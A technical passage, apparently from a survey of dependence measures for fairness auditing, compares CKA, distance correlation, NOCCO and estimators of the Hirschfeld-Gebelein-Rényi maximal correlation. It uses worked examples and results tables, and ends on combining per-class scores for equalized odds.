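These values do not depend on the bandwidth. For a 0/1 variable, a Gaussian kernel introduces a factor 2(1 − κ) in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels even if Ŷ and S have different bandwidths. The kernels that gave HSIC values between 0.00014 and 0.01 in the previous section all give the same CKA.

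The two CKAs differ for the same reason as the Pearson correlations, which is that the decisions vary less when Y = 0. Let g be the gap, p the share of one group and q the overall selection rate in the class. Then

CKA = g² · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The numerator is the variance of Ŷ due to the difference between the groups, and the denominator is the total variance of Ŷ. The numerator is 0.01 in both classes, which is 4.8% of the total variance when the predictor selects 70% of people and 6.3% when it selects 20%.

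CKA can therefore rank two predictors differently from the gap. Suppose that, among people with Y = 0, a predictor selects 10 of the 100 in group a and none in group b. Its gap is 0.1, half the gap in the class Y = 1, but its CKA is 0.053, higher than the 0.048 for Y = 1. Because g is squared, halving the gap in the class Y = 1 while keeping the overall rate at 0.7 would cut CKA to a quarter, 0.012.

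CKA also depends on group size, though less than HSIC does. If group a made up only 5% of the class Y = 1 and the selection rates stayed the same, CKA would fall by a factor of 6, from 0.048 to 0.008, while HSIC would fall by a factor of 28.

### When almost all predictions are the same

Suppose a model scores everyone in group a at 0.501 and everyone in group b at 0.500. The gap is negligible for most purposes, and HSIC with linear kernels is about 0.00000006. But group membership accounts for all the variation in the scores, so CKA is 1, its maximum. CKA is still 1 if the gap shrinks to a millionth.

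When the predicted scores are all exactly equal, CKA is 0/0 and so undefined. Cortes and colleagues exclude this case from their definition, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* sets an equivalent measure to 0. Zero is the sensible choice for an audit, since a constant predictor satisfies equalized odds, but CKA can then jump from 1 to 0 after a tiny change in the predictions.

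This can also make training unstable. Shrinking all predictions towards their mean doesn't lower a CKA penalty with a linear kernel on Ŷ, which is an advantage over HSIC. But if the spread of the predictions falls by a factor of 10, the gradient of the penalty becomes 10 times larger. Adding a small constant to the denominator limits the gradient, but then the score depends on scale again. In the example with scores of 0.501 and 0.500, adding 0.000001 reduces CKA from 1 to 0.06. An auditor should check the variance of Ŷ, or the gap itself, before drawing conclusions from a high CKA. Small samples also push CKA upwards.

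### Distance correlation

Distance covariance starts from distances between records instead of similarities. Huang and Liu (2024) use it as a training penalty in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*. They compute the distance between every pair of predictions and between every pair of sensitive values, centre both tables by rows and columns, multiply them entry by entry, and divide the sum by n². The population value is zero only when the two variables are independent. Distance covariance needs no bandwidth and works for vectors of any length. According to Huang and Liu, two earlier fairness methods based on distance covariance relied on assumptions about the distribution of the data, which the sample version avoids.

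Despite the different starting point, distance covariance is a form of HSIC, as Zhang, Filippi and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*, explain. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = ½ (|x| + |x′| − |x − x′|).

Centring removes |x| and |x′| and leaves −½ times the centred distance. The minus signs cancel when we multiply the two matrices, so distance covariance is 4 times HSIC with this kernel. Dividing by the two norms removes the 4 and gives CKA. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio distance correlation, although the name often refers to its square root. For the class Y = 1 the ratio is 0.048, as before, and its square root is 0.218, which equals the Pearson correlation.

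### NOCCO

The normalised cross-covariance operator (NOCCO) rescales more thoroughly. CKA divides the whole of HSIC by a single number, so features with a large variance still dominate it. NOCCO first whitens each variable, which means rescaling its features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. If Σ_ŶS is the table of covariances between features of Ŷ and features of S, the whitened table is

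V = Σ_ŶŶ^(−1/2) · Σ_ŶS · Σ_SS^(−1/2).

The entries of the normalised cross-covariance operator are correlations, and the sum of their squares is the NOCCO measure of dependence. Li and colleagues estimate it as tr(R_Ŷ R_S), where R_Ŷ = K_c(K_c + nεI)⁻¹ and R_S is the same expression for S. The small constant ε keeps the inverse stable.

If each variable has only one centred feature, as in the running example, NOCCO equals CKA apart from the effect of ε. They differ in the earlier example where group a scores 0.5 and group b scores 0.2 or 0.8. The table uses a linear kernel on S and sets ε to 0.001.

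| Kernel on Ŷ | HSIC | CKA | NOCCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.00035 | 0.034 | 0.58 |
| Distance kernel | 0.0094 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

The score determines the group exactly, since only members of group a score 0.5. NOCCO is close to 1 for most of the kernels, whereas CKA ranges from 0.034 to 0.83. So CKA depends on the bandwidth for continuous scores, although it does not for two binary variables. At σ = 1, most of the variance in the kernel features comes from the difference between 0.2 and 0.8, which does not help identify the group. CKA gives this direction the most weight, while NOCCO removes that weighting by whitening the features.

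Whitening also amplifies features that barely vary, which may be mostly noise. If all 200 people in a class have different scores and ε is close to zero, R_Ŷ becomes the centring matrix H, and NOCCO with a Gaussian kernel on Ŷ is 1 for any binary S, even if S is independent of Ŷ. NOCCO can also exceed 1. If the predictions determine which of three groups a person belongs to, and S has a kernel that equals 1 within a group and 0 otherwise, NOCCO is 2.

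Li and colleagues turned to NOCCO because tuning the bandwidth of the kernel on S can lower an HSIC penalty without making the model fairer. The learning problem has no exact solution with the full NOCCO penalty, so they whitened only S. If the kernel on S is rich enough, the resulting penalty equals the most variance in the predictions that any function of S can explain, whatever the bandwidth.

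They tested this on synthetic data with 700 training records, using 25 penalty weights and 50 repetitions. The normalised penalty gave a better trade-off between error and dependence than the plain HSIC penalty, whether they measured dependence by HSIC or by mutual information. The FairCOCCO score is a related measure that adds conditioning on the label.

### Papers use the same names for different formulas

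A measure reported as HSIC may be CKA. The 2026 thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* includes CONDOR, a method for detecting whether a ranking depends on protected attributes after accounting for legitimate features. CONDOR uses a separate test for unconditional dependence, which the thesis calls HSIC, but the printed formula is CKA because it divides the trace by the square root of the product of the two self-traces.

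CONDOR's main score, which the thesis calls a distance correlation, is also CKA. The method starts from Gram matrices K̃ with the influence of the legitimate features removed, and converts them to distances D_ij = K̃_ii + K̃_jj − 2K̃_ij. Centring removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the centred K̃. The factors of −2 cancel in the ratio.

The thesis compares CONDOR with the kernel-based conditional independence statistic (KCI), which it describes as normalised by the kernels' self-variances. Normalised this way, KCI has the same value as CONDOR if both use the same kernels and the same adjustment for legitimate features. But when the researchers replaced the protected attribute with random noise, KCI wrongly found dependence and CONDOR did not. The difference must come from other choices, such as the kernels or how each method calculates its p-value.

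Taking a square root also changes how a score grows with bias. The thesis says that its score grows in proportion to a small bias, but its proof is for the square root of the formula in its algorithm. Without the square root, the score grows with the square of the bias, so doubling a small bias roughly quadruples the score.

*Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) has the opposite confusion. It uses "centered kernel alignment" for tr(HKHL), which has no denominator and equals HSIC multiplied by n². Cortes and colleagues call HSIC "unnormalized alignment". Scoring a variable against itself helps tell the two measures apart, because the result is always 1 for CKA but usually not for HSIC.

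### Selecting features that carry little sensitive information

Xing and colleagues used their trace to choose input features before training any model. Their method, FUFS, looks for a subset of features that aligns closely with the full set but weakly with the protected attributes. It also gathers a second subset that aligns strongly with the protected attributes, to keep those features out of the first.

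They tested FUFS on four datasets by grouping the records into two clusters using only the selected features. Their fairness metric, balance, is the smallest share that either protected group has in any cluster, so it is at most 0.5. Accuracy measures how well the clusters match the true ones. For each metric, the table compares FUFS with the best-scoring of five feature selection methods that ignore fairness.

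| Dataset | Protected attribute | Balance, FUFS | Balance, best other | Accuracy, FUFS | Accuracy, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google+ | Gender | 0.301 | 0.228 | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| Toxicity | Comment mentions women | 0.409 | 0.334 | 0.701 | 0.803 |
| Adolescent | Sex | 0.407 | 0.380 | 0.553 | 0.562 |
| Crime | Share of Black residents | 0.204 | 0.208 | 0.758 | 0.774 |

On Google+, four of the five other methods had a balance of 0.004 or less, meaning that at least one cluster consisted almost entirely of one gender. FUFS improved balance there with almost no loss of accuracy. The results for Toxicity and Crime are harder to interpret, because Xing and colleagues report each metric at the number of features that gave its best value. On Toxicity, FUFS reached its best balance with 15% of the features but its best accuracy with 40%.

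The missing denominator may also affect which features FUFS selects. FUFS gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and lowering the weights can shrink the trace with the protected attributes even when the remaining variation is just as closely related to them. CKA would correct for at least the overall shrinkage. Neither the trace nor CKA would target equalized odds, because FUFS does not use the labels.

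## Computing the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation

HSIC, CKA and NOCCO add up covariances or correlations over the features of a chosen kernel. The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation (HGR) keeps only the strongest correlation, and any function can serve as a feature:

HGR(Ŷ, S) = sup ρ(f(Ŷ), g(S)).

Here f and g can be any real-valued functions for which f(Ŷ) and g(S) have finite, nonzero variance, and sup means the maximum, or the limit the correlations approach if there is no maximum. Pearson's correlation doesn't change when we shift a variable or multiply it by a positive number, so we can require f(Ŷ) and g(S) to have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is then E[f(Ŷ)g(S)].

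The definition contains no kernel and no bandwidth. The difficulty lies in the search, because nobody can try every function.

### What the values 0 and 1 mean

Rényi's *On Measures of Dependence* (1959) lists seven properties that a measure of dependence should have and shows that the maximal correlation has all of them. It exists for any two variables that are not constant, is symmetric, and lies between 0 and 1. The other four properties concern independence, one-to-one transformations, functional dependence and Gaussian variables.

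HGR is 0 exactly when Ŷ and S are independent. To see why, let f equal 1 when Ŷ lies in a set A and 0 otherwise, and let g do the same for S and a set B. Their covariance is P(Ŷ ∈ A, S ∈ B) − P(Ŷ ∈ A) · P(S ∈ B). If HGR is 0, this covariance is 0 for all A and B, which is the definition of independence. CKA has this property only with characteristic kernels.

HGR does not change under one-to-one transformations of either variable. It is the same whether age is recorded in years, in months or in an arbitrary code. HGR therefore does not measure the size of a gap in the original units, which matters when interpreting a score.

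HGR is 1 if either variable is a function of the other. When the predictor selects only the 40-year-old from three people aged 20, 40 and 60, Pearson's correlation between age and selection is 0, but HGR is 1 because g can map age 40 to 1 and the other ages to 0. HGR is also 1 in the example where group a scores 0.5 and group b scores 0.2 or 0.8, since the score determines the group.

But HGR can also be 1 when neither variable determines the other. *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, 2015) states that HGR is 1 when some non-constant f(Ŷ) and g(S) are equal with probability 1. Suppose a risk score is exactly 0 for everyone over 80, who make up 1% of a label class, and is positive and unrelated to age for everyone else. Let f be 1 when the score is 0 and g be 1 when age is over 80, with both 0 otherwise. Then f and g are always equal,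 so HGR is 1, although age has no influence on the scores of the other 99%.

Rényi gives a more extreme case, in which a point is drawn uniformly from a region between two curves that touch at the origin. If f and g are both indicators of values between 0 and ε, their correlation approaches 1 as ε shrinks, even though the share of the population in that range approaches 0. The maximal correlation is therefore 1, although no pair of functions reaches it.

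For jointly Gaussian variables, HGR equals the absolute Pearson correlation, so transforming the variables cannot strengthen their correlation. Exact values are also known for a few other distributions, including the uniform distribution on the unit disc, for which Rényi reports an HGR of 1/3. The coordinates U and V of a point drawn from it have a Pearson correlation of 0, and the average of each given the other is also 0. But U² and V² have a correlation of size 1/3, because the average of V² given U is (1 − U²)/3.

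### Yes/no decisions

When Ŷ is a yes/no decision, any function of it is just a shifted and rescaled copy, so only g matters. The best g(S) is the selection rate at each value of S, which gives

HGR² = Var(E[Ŷ | S]) / Var(Ŷ).

This is the share of the variance in decisions that S explains. Rényi calls its square root the correlation ratio and shows that it never exceeds HGR.

In the earlier age example, the predictor selects 80% of people aged 30 to 50, who make up half the population, and 60% of the rest. The selection rate has variance 0.01 and the decision has variance 0.21, so HGR = √(0.01/0.21) = 0.218. Pearson's correlation between the decision and age is 0, and the best single cut-off, at 30 or at 50, gives a correlation of 0.126. HGR is higher because it uses the whole band from 30 to 50, which nobody has to specify in advance.

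### The second singular value

If both variables take finitely many values, we can compute HGR exactly. Mary and colleagues brought the method into fairness research from a 1975 theorem by Hans Witsenhausen. Let π(u, v) be the share of people with Ŷ = u and S = v, and let π(u) and π(v) be the shares for each variable alone. Define the matrix

Q(u, v) = π(u, v) / √(π(u) π(v)).

Then HGR(Ŷ, S) is the second largest singular value of Q.

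To prove this, we set a(u) = f(u)√π(u) and b(v) = g(v)√π(v). Then

E[f(Ŷ)g(S)] = Σ π(u, v) f(u) g(v) = Σ a(u) Q(u, v) b(v) = aᵀQb.

Because f and g have mean 0, a is perpendicular to the vector with entries √π(u), and b to the vector with entries √π(v). These vectors correspond to the constant functions f = 1 and g = 1. Because f and g also have variance 1, a and b have length 1.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *An Efficient Approach to Informative Feature Extraction from Multimodal Data* that the lists √π(u) and √π(v) are the top pair of singular vectors of Q. The squared length of Qb is the average of E[g(S) | Ŷ]². This is at most E[g(S)²] = 1, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the constant function g = 1 reaches this bound. Requiring f and g to have mean 0 therefore excludes the top pair, and the largest remaining value of aᵀQb is the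 second singular value. Dividing the second pair of singular vectors by √π(u) and √π(v) gives the best f and g.

For the class Y = 1 of the running example, Q is as follows.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.4 / √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.676 | 0.3 / √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.507 |
| Rejected | 0.1 / √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.258 | 0.2 / √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.516 |

The product of a 2-by-2 matrix's singular values is the absolute value of its determinant. The first singular value is 1, so the second, which is the HGR, is 0.676 × 0.516 − 0.507 × 0.258 = 0.218. In the class Y = 0, the determinant is −0.25, so HGR is 0.25. These two HGR values equal the absolute Pearson correlations and the square roots of the CKA values, 0.048 and 0.063. Like HSIC and CKA, HGR does not show the sign of the correlation.

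The theorem also covers continuous variables if we replace shares with densities. *On Conditional Correlations* (2018) requires the integral of Q² to be finite.

### The χ² upper bound

The squares of all the entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values. If σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = HGR, σ₃ and so on are the singular values of Q, then

Σ Q(u, v)² − 1 = σ₂² + σ₃² + … ≥ HGR².

The left side is the χ² divergence between the joint distribution of Ŷ and S and the distribution they would have if they were independent. When computed from a table of counts, it equals the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of records. It is convenient as a training penalty because it requires only a sum of squares and no singular values.

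As Asoodeh and colleagues point out, the bound is exact when either variable has two values, because σ₂ is then the only term. For a yes/no decision, χ² therefore equals HGR² whatever the type of S. In the running example, both are 0.048 for Y = 1 and 0.0625 for Y = 0. If the variable with fewer values has m values, the sum has at most m − 1 terms, none larger than HGR². So χ² is at most (m − 1) · HGR², as *Maximal Correlation Secrecy* (2014) notes. If the predictions determine which of three equal groups a person belongs to, HGR is 1 and χ² is 2. NOCCO also gave 2 in that case, because for categorical variables it equals the same sum when ε is negligible.

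For continuous variables, the bound can be very loose. If Ŷ and S are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the singular values after the first are |ρ|, |ρ|², |ρ|³, …, so χ² = ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | HGR | χ² | Upper bound on HGR (√χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.26 | 2.06 |

The χ² bound is almost exact at 0.2 but useless at 0.9, where it exceeds 1, the maximum possible HGR. Grari and colleagues warn in their 2019 preprint that minimising χ² may therefore penalise some good models too heavily.

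### Why the sample version is always 1

An auditor has only a sample from the true distribution. When both variables take few values, we can fill Q with the observed shares, as above, and the plug-in estimate works. It fails completely for continuous scores.

Suppose three people have scores of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.77 and are aged 52, 23 and 38. Let g leave age unchanged, and let f(0.31) = 52, f(0.42) = 23 and f(0.77) = 38. The two transformed variables are identical, so their correlation is 1. The same construction works for any number of people, even if the scores are unrelated to age. *The Randomized Dependence Coefficient* (Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf, 2013) makes this argument for two independent Gaussian variables, whose true HGR is 0. The construction needs distinct values in only one variable. If 200 people in a label class all have different scores, f can map each score to that person's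 group.

Collecting more records brings the sample's distribution closer to the true one, but the sample's HGR stays at 1 even when the true HGR is 0. Móri and Székely prove in *Four simple axioms of dependence measures* that any measure unaffected by all one-to-one transformations must have jumps of this kind. This invariance means that HGR doesn't depend on units or bandwidths, but it also makes HGR impossible to estimate without further assumptions.

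Every practical estimator therefore restricts the transformations or smooths the data. The estimate is too low if the restriction is so tight that it misses real dependence, and too high if the restriction is so loose that it fits noise. The simplest restriction is to divide both variables into bins and treat them as categorical, though sparse bins still inflate the estimate.

### Density estimation on a grid

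Within each label class, Mary and colleagues place a small Gaussian bump on each record's pair (Ŷ, S) and sum the bumps to get a smooth estimate of the joint density. They evaluate this density on a grid and treat the grid as a table. The second singular value of the resulting Q estimates HGR, and the sum of squares gives the χ² penalty for training. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) also describes this way of extending HGR to continuous variables by discretising the density.

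The penalty is differentiable, so a neural network can train on it. The result is the same on every run, but it depends on the width of the bumps. According to Grari and colleagues' preprint, Mary and colleagues set this width by Silverman's rule, a standard formula for density estimation, which may not suit every dataset.

Smoothing lowers the estimate, because replacing each record with a bump is like adding independent noise to both variables. Suppose Ŷ and S are jointly Gaussian with a true HGR of 0.5, and the bumps have a width of 0.4 standard deviations. Each variance grows by 16% while the covariance stays the same, so HGR falls to 0.5/1.16 = 0.43. Smoothing also blurs abrupt changes in the relationship, such as a cut-off at a certain age. The χ² penalty can instead overestimate HGR², because it is an upper bound on it.

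The 2019 preprint replaces the density estimate with a neural network, using a formula that expresses χ² as a maximum over functions h of the pair (Ŷ, S):

χ² = sup E_joint[h] − E_indep[h + h²/4].

The first average is over real records. The second is over artificial records that combine one person's prediction with another person's sensitive attribute, which makes the two independent. Since a network can represent only some functions, the estimate tends to fall below the true χ². The true χ² is an upper bound on HGR², so an estimate below it could be above or below HGR². On Gaussian data, the estimate stayed above HGR² throughout. Recent work still uses the χ² bound, and *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) describes an estimate based on a similar formula.

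### Two neural networks

In *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki estimate HGR directly with two neural networks, f for the predictions and g for the sensitive values. For each batch of records, the method standardizes each network's outputs within the batch, multiplies the two outputs for each record and averages the products. It then adjusts both networks to increase this average, and repeats until the average stops rising.

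When the estimate serves as a training penalty, the two networks are trained to raise the correlation while the predictor is trained to reduce both it and the prediction error. The estimate is differentiable, but it varies between runs because the starting weights and batches are random.

Grari and colleagues tested the neural estimate on 500 pairs from each of four nonlinear relationships, with and without added noise. Pearson's correlation was 0 in all four. Without noise, the true HGR was 1, and only the neural estimate reached 1 on the two relationships that were discontinuous or changed very rapidly. With noise, the neural estimate was always the highest of the three compared. They took this as a sign of accuracy, reasoning that maximizing over a restricted set of functions cannot give a value above the true maximum.

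That reasoning holds only for the sample. The networks maximize correlation on the training records, where the maximum over all functions is 1, so an estimate below 1 can still be far above the population's true HGR. Grari and colleagues hint at this when they call their estimate a lower bound "at least on the training data set".

The preprint also scores the same models with three estimators that measure dependence between Ŷ and S without conditioning on Y. The table gives averages over five test sets for an ordinary neural network and for one trained to lower the neural estimate.

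| Prediction task | Sensitive attribute | Model | Two networks | RDC | Density on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child poverty in US census tracts | Share of women | Ordinary | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.181 |
| | | With penalty | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Motor insurance claims | Driver's age | Ordinary | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.175 |
| | | With penalty | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Violent crime in US communities | Share of an ethnic group | Ordinary | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
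| | | With penalty | 0.356 | 0.171 | 0.097 |

The penalty reduced dependence according to all three estimators, but their estimates of how much remains differ. The gap is widest on the crime data, which has the fewest records, where estimates for the penalised model range from 0.097 to 0.356. Since none of the estimates was fully reliable, Grari and colleagues added a cruder check, which divides the test records into 50 equal groups by S and averages how far each group's mean prediction lies from the overall mean.

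### Random sinusoids

The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC) of Lopez-Paz and colleagues restricts f and g to weighted sums of randomly chosen sine waves.

1. Replace each value with its rank divided by the number of records. This makes the result independent of units and of any increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm of income.
2. Draw k random frequencies for each variable, and compute the sine and cosine of the ranks at each frequency. With k = 10, the value that Lopez-Paz and colleagues used, each record gets 20 numbers for Ŷ and 20 for S.
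3. Find the weighted sum of the first 20 numbers and the weighted sum of the second 20 that have the highest correlation with each other. This is canonical correlation analysis, which reduces to an eigenvalue problem.

The coefficient works for vectors as well as single numbers, so S can include several attributes. Its value varies between runs because the frequencies are random. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) classes it as not differentiable. This is because its first step uses ranks, and a small change in one prediction usually leaves every rank unchanged.

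Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested how well RDC distinguishes dependent from independent samples, using 500 samples of 500 records for each of eight patterns. It did well on patterns such as circles, where neither variable is a function of the other. It did worse on straight lines, because it overfitted the noise, and on step functions, because sums of smooth waves cannot reproduce a jump. Its estimate can therefore be too high or too low. With at least as many waves as records, it reaches 1 even when the variables are independent.

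### Soft-HGR

The search for several transformations at once requires whitening them, which is slow and can be numerically unstable. Wang and colleagues drop the requirement and subtract a penalty instead. Their objective, Soft-HGR, is the maximum of

E[f(Ŷ)ᵀ g(S)] − ½ tr(cov(f(Ŷ)) · cov(g(S))),

where f and g are now lists of k functions with mean 0. They derive it by looking for the simplest matrix that approximates Q after removing its top singular pair.

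With k = 1, the Soft-HGR value is HGR²/2 rather than HGR. If f and g are multiples of the best standardised transformations and c is the product of the two multipliers, the objective is c · HGR − c²/2, which is largest when c = HGR. The running example therefore gives 0.024 for Y = 1 and 0.031 for Y = 0, where HGR is 0.218 and 0.25. With larger k, Soft-HGR is half the sum of the k largest squared singular values after the first, and it approaches half of χ² as k grows.

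*A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) uses Soft-HGR as a training penalty. Neural networks represent the transformations, so the penalty is differentiable but varies between runs. It can also overfit in the same way as the method with two standardised networks. If training stops early, the value is too low.

To target equalized odds, Lee and colleagues subtract the Soft-HGR between the model's features and Y from the Soft-HGR between those features and the pair (S, Y). For the decisions in the running example, the difference is 0.146 − 0.126 = 0.020. It is positive even though the HGR between Ŷ and S is 0 on the pooled records.

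They found that Soft-HGR ran about five times faster than the χ² penalty of Mary and colleagues on the crime data. Models trained with Soft-HGR were no better when scored with the HGR estimate of Mary and colleagues, but modestly better when scored with mutual information.

### Polynomials

Giuliani and Lombardi restrict f and g to polynomials:

f(Ŷ) = α₁Ŷ + α₂Ŷ² + … + α_hŶʰ and g(S) = β₁S + β₂S² + … + β_kSᵏ.

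The estimate is the highest correlation that any weights α and β can reach. The last step of RDC solves the same problem, but with random sinusoids instead of powers. Giuliani and Lombardi rewrite it as a least-squares problem with one constraint and solve it numerically, which gives the same result on every run. The numerical search for the weights is hard to differentiate, but the correlation is differentiable when the chosen weights are held fixed, which is enough for training.

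The user controls the restriction through the degrees h and k. Raising a degree never lowers the estimate, since the higher-degree polynomials include the lower-degree ones. An auditor can therefore keep raising the degree until the estimate levels off. The weights also show the form of the dependence. In the example where group a scores 0.5 and group b scores 0.2 or 0.8, the estimate is 0 when Ŷ has degree 1 and rises to 1 at degree 2, because (Ŷ − 0.5)² separates the groups.

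Polynomials approximate functions with jumps poorly. In the example where selection is higher between the ages of 30 and 50, the true HGR is 0.218, but a polynomial in age reaches only 0.183 at degree 2 or 3 and 0.198 at degree 4 or 5. If S is a categorical variable with m numerical codes, a polynomial of degree m − 1 can represent any function of S, so the arbitrary order of the codes doesn't matter.

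Giuliani and Lombardi also offer a faster version that transforms only one variable at a time. It computes one estimate with a polynomial of Ŷ and the original S, another with a polynomial of S and the original Ŷ, and keeps the larger. Each estimate is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact gradient. This version misses dependence that appears only when both variables are transformed, as with the disc.

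The table lists the properties of each estimator.

| Estimator | What limits f and g | Same result on every run | Differentiable | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density on a grid | Width of the bumps | Yes | Yes | Often low; its χ² penalty can far exceed HGR² |
| Two networks | Network size and training | No | Yes | High when data are noisy |
| RDC | Number of random waves | No | No | Low for jumps, high for noise |
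| Soft-HGR | Network size and training | No | Yes | Half of HGR² by design; can overfit |
| Two polynomials | Degrees h and k | Yes | Yes | Low if the degree is too small |
| One polynomial | Degree, one variable at a time | Yes | Yes | Low if both variables need transforming |

### The 2025 comparison

Giuliani and Lombardi compared their two versions, using polynomials of degree 5, with the density, neural and RDC estimators on synthetic data. They took several known relationships, added Gaussian noise at increasing levels, and ran each test 10 times on each of 10 noise samples. As a reference value, they used the Pearson correlation after applying the transformations that are best without noise, such as squaring both variables for points on a circle.

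Most estimators gave similar results, but the density estimator often fell below the reference value. The estimator with two polynomials stayed close to the reference value on every relationship except V = sin(U²), which probably needs polynomials of higher degree. The estimator with one polynomial was the fastest but failed on the circle. The neural and RDC estimates varied most. In a separate test with 30 random seeds, the neural estimate fluctuated strongly and RDC had occasional large peaks, while the polynomial estimate did not change.

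On the circle, the neural estimate was higher than the reference value. The true HGR may also be above the reference, because the transformations that are best without noise need not be best with it. But when Giuliani and Lombardi applied the learned transformations to new points from the same noisy circle, the correlation did not hold, which is what we would expect if the networks had fitted noise. The learned transformations were also erratic in some regions, while the polynomials were unstable almost only at the edges. Polynomials of degree 2, which match the true relationship, were more stable still. The neural estimate was also highest under noise in the 2020 experiments of Grari and colleagues, but those experiments did not test the transformations on new data.

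To choose a degree, Giuliani and Lombardi computed the estimate for different combinations of h and k on three pairs of variables from real datasets: income and child poverty in the US census, the share of white residents and violent crime in US communities, and age and income in Adult. Degrees of about 3 were enough for all three pairs, since lower degrees underestimated the correlation and higher ones added little. However, all three pairs come from the raw data, and the experiment did not test predictions against sensitive attributes within a label class. Predictions that depend on an age threshold could need higher degrees.

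They also used the estimators to train neural networks to predict an outcome while keeping the estimated HGR between Ŷ and a continuous sensitive attribute below a limit. This constraint did not condition on Y. The table gives averages over five-fold cross-validation. The score is R² for the first two datasets and the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives) for Adult.

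| Dataset and limit | Estimator | HGR, training | HGR, validation | Score, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0.4 | None | – | – | 0.69 |
| | Two polynomials | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| | One polynomial | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| | Two networks | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Communities, 0.3 | None | – | – | 0.52 |
| | Two polynomials | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| | One polynomial | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
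| | Two networks | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Adult, 0.2 | None | – | – | 0.91 |
| | Two polynomials | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| | One polynomial | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| | Two networks | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

Each row measures HGR with the estimator used to train that row's model, so the HGR values are not directly comparable across rows. An estimate of 0.36 with one polynomial can miss dependence that two polynomials would detect. The scores are nearly the same for all three estimators, with differences within the variation between folds.

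With all three estimators, the models stayed within the limit on Census and Adult in both training and validation. On Communities, they met the limit in training but exceeded it in validation, and the neural estimate was the furthest over, at 0.46 against a limit of 0.3. Communities has only about 2,000 records, so each validation fold has about 400. Part of the excess may come from the predictor, which was less fair on new data, and part from the estimator, which fits noise more easily with fewer records.

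## Conditioning on the label

To measure violations of equalized odds, an analyst must compute HSIC, CKA or HGR with Y held fixed. If Y takes only a few values, this means computing the measure separately in each label class. If Y is continuous, few records share a value, so the analyst must either bin Y or model how Ŷ and S vary with it.

### Combining the label classes

A method that only removes dependence can treat the classes separately. To achieve equalized odds, *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* (2019) searches kernel feature space for directions that carry information about a protected attribute, once among the records with Y = 1 and once among the others. It then builds a fair subspace from directions uncorrelated with all those it found. For equal opportunity, it searches only the records with Y = 1.

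An auditor usually wants one number, and the common ways to combine the per-class values are the maximum, the mean weighted by class size, and the sum. The table applies all three to the running example and to two other invented predictors.

| Predictor | HGR in each class | Maximum | Weighted mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.218 and 0.25, equally common | 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.468 |
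| Unfair in a rare class | 0.5 in 5% of records, 0 in the rest | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Slightly unfair everywhere | 0.05 in each of ten classes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The weighted mean barely reflects the second predictor's violation, which is a problem when the rare class is the important one, such as patients who have a disease. The maximum reveals that violation, but it would be the same if the violation were equally large in the other 95% of records, and in small samples it tends to come from the noisiest class. The sum grows with the number of classes, can exceed 1, and does not distinguish the second predictor from the third.

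Squaring a measure before averaging it over classes can also change which predictor looks worse. Suppose that, in two equally common classes, predictor A has an HGR of 0.3 in both, while B has 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. Mean HGR is 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B, so A looks worse. For yes/no decisions, CKA with linear kernels and S coded 0/1 equals HGR squared. Mean CKA is therefore 0.09 for A and 0.125 for B, which makes B look worse.

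*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trains neural networks with a distance-covariance penalty. Its error bound for equalized odds depends on the class weights through the constant Σ π_k / P(Y = k), where π_k is the weight on class k. If the weights equal the class frequencies, the constant is the number of classes, which is 2 for a binary label. If both classes get a weight of 0.5 and one holds 5% of the records, the constant is 10.5, so the guarantee is looser. The paper concludes that neither weighting is always better, and that the choice should depend on which classes the guarantee is meant to protect.

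### Effects that cancel

The three summaries above combine nonnegative scores, so violations in different classes cannot cancel, but they could if a method added signed effects before taking the magnitude of the sum. This cancellation is why unconditional HSIC is zero in the running example, and Ritov and colleagues object to demographic parity on the same grounds.

A measure designed for equalized odds can have the same problem. Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, propose a statistic called EO_k for two groups and a binary label. Let μ_a^y be the average kernel feature of the predictions in group a and class y, and μ_b^y the same for group b. With a characteristic kernel, equalized odds holds exactly when μ_a^0 = μ_b^0 and μ_a^1 = μ_b^1. Instead of measuring these two differences separately, EO_k adds them and takes the length of the result:

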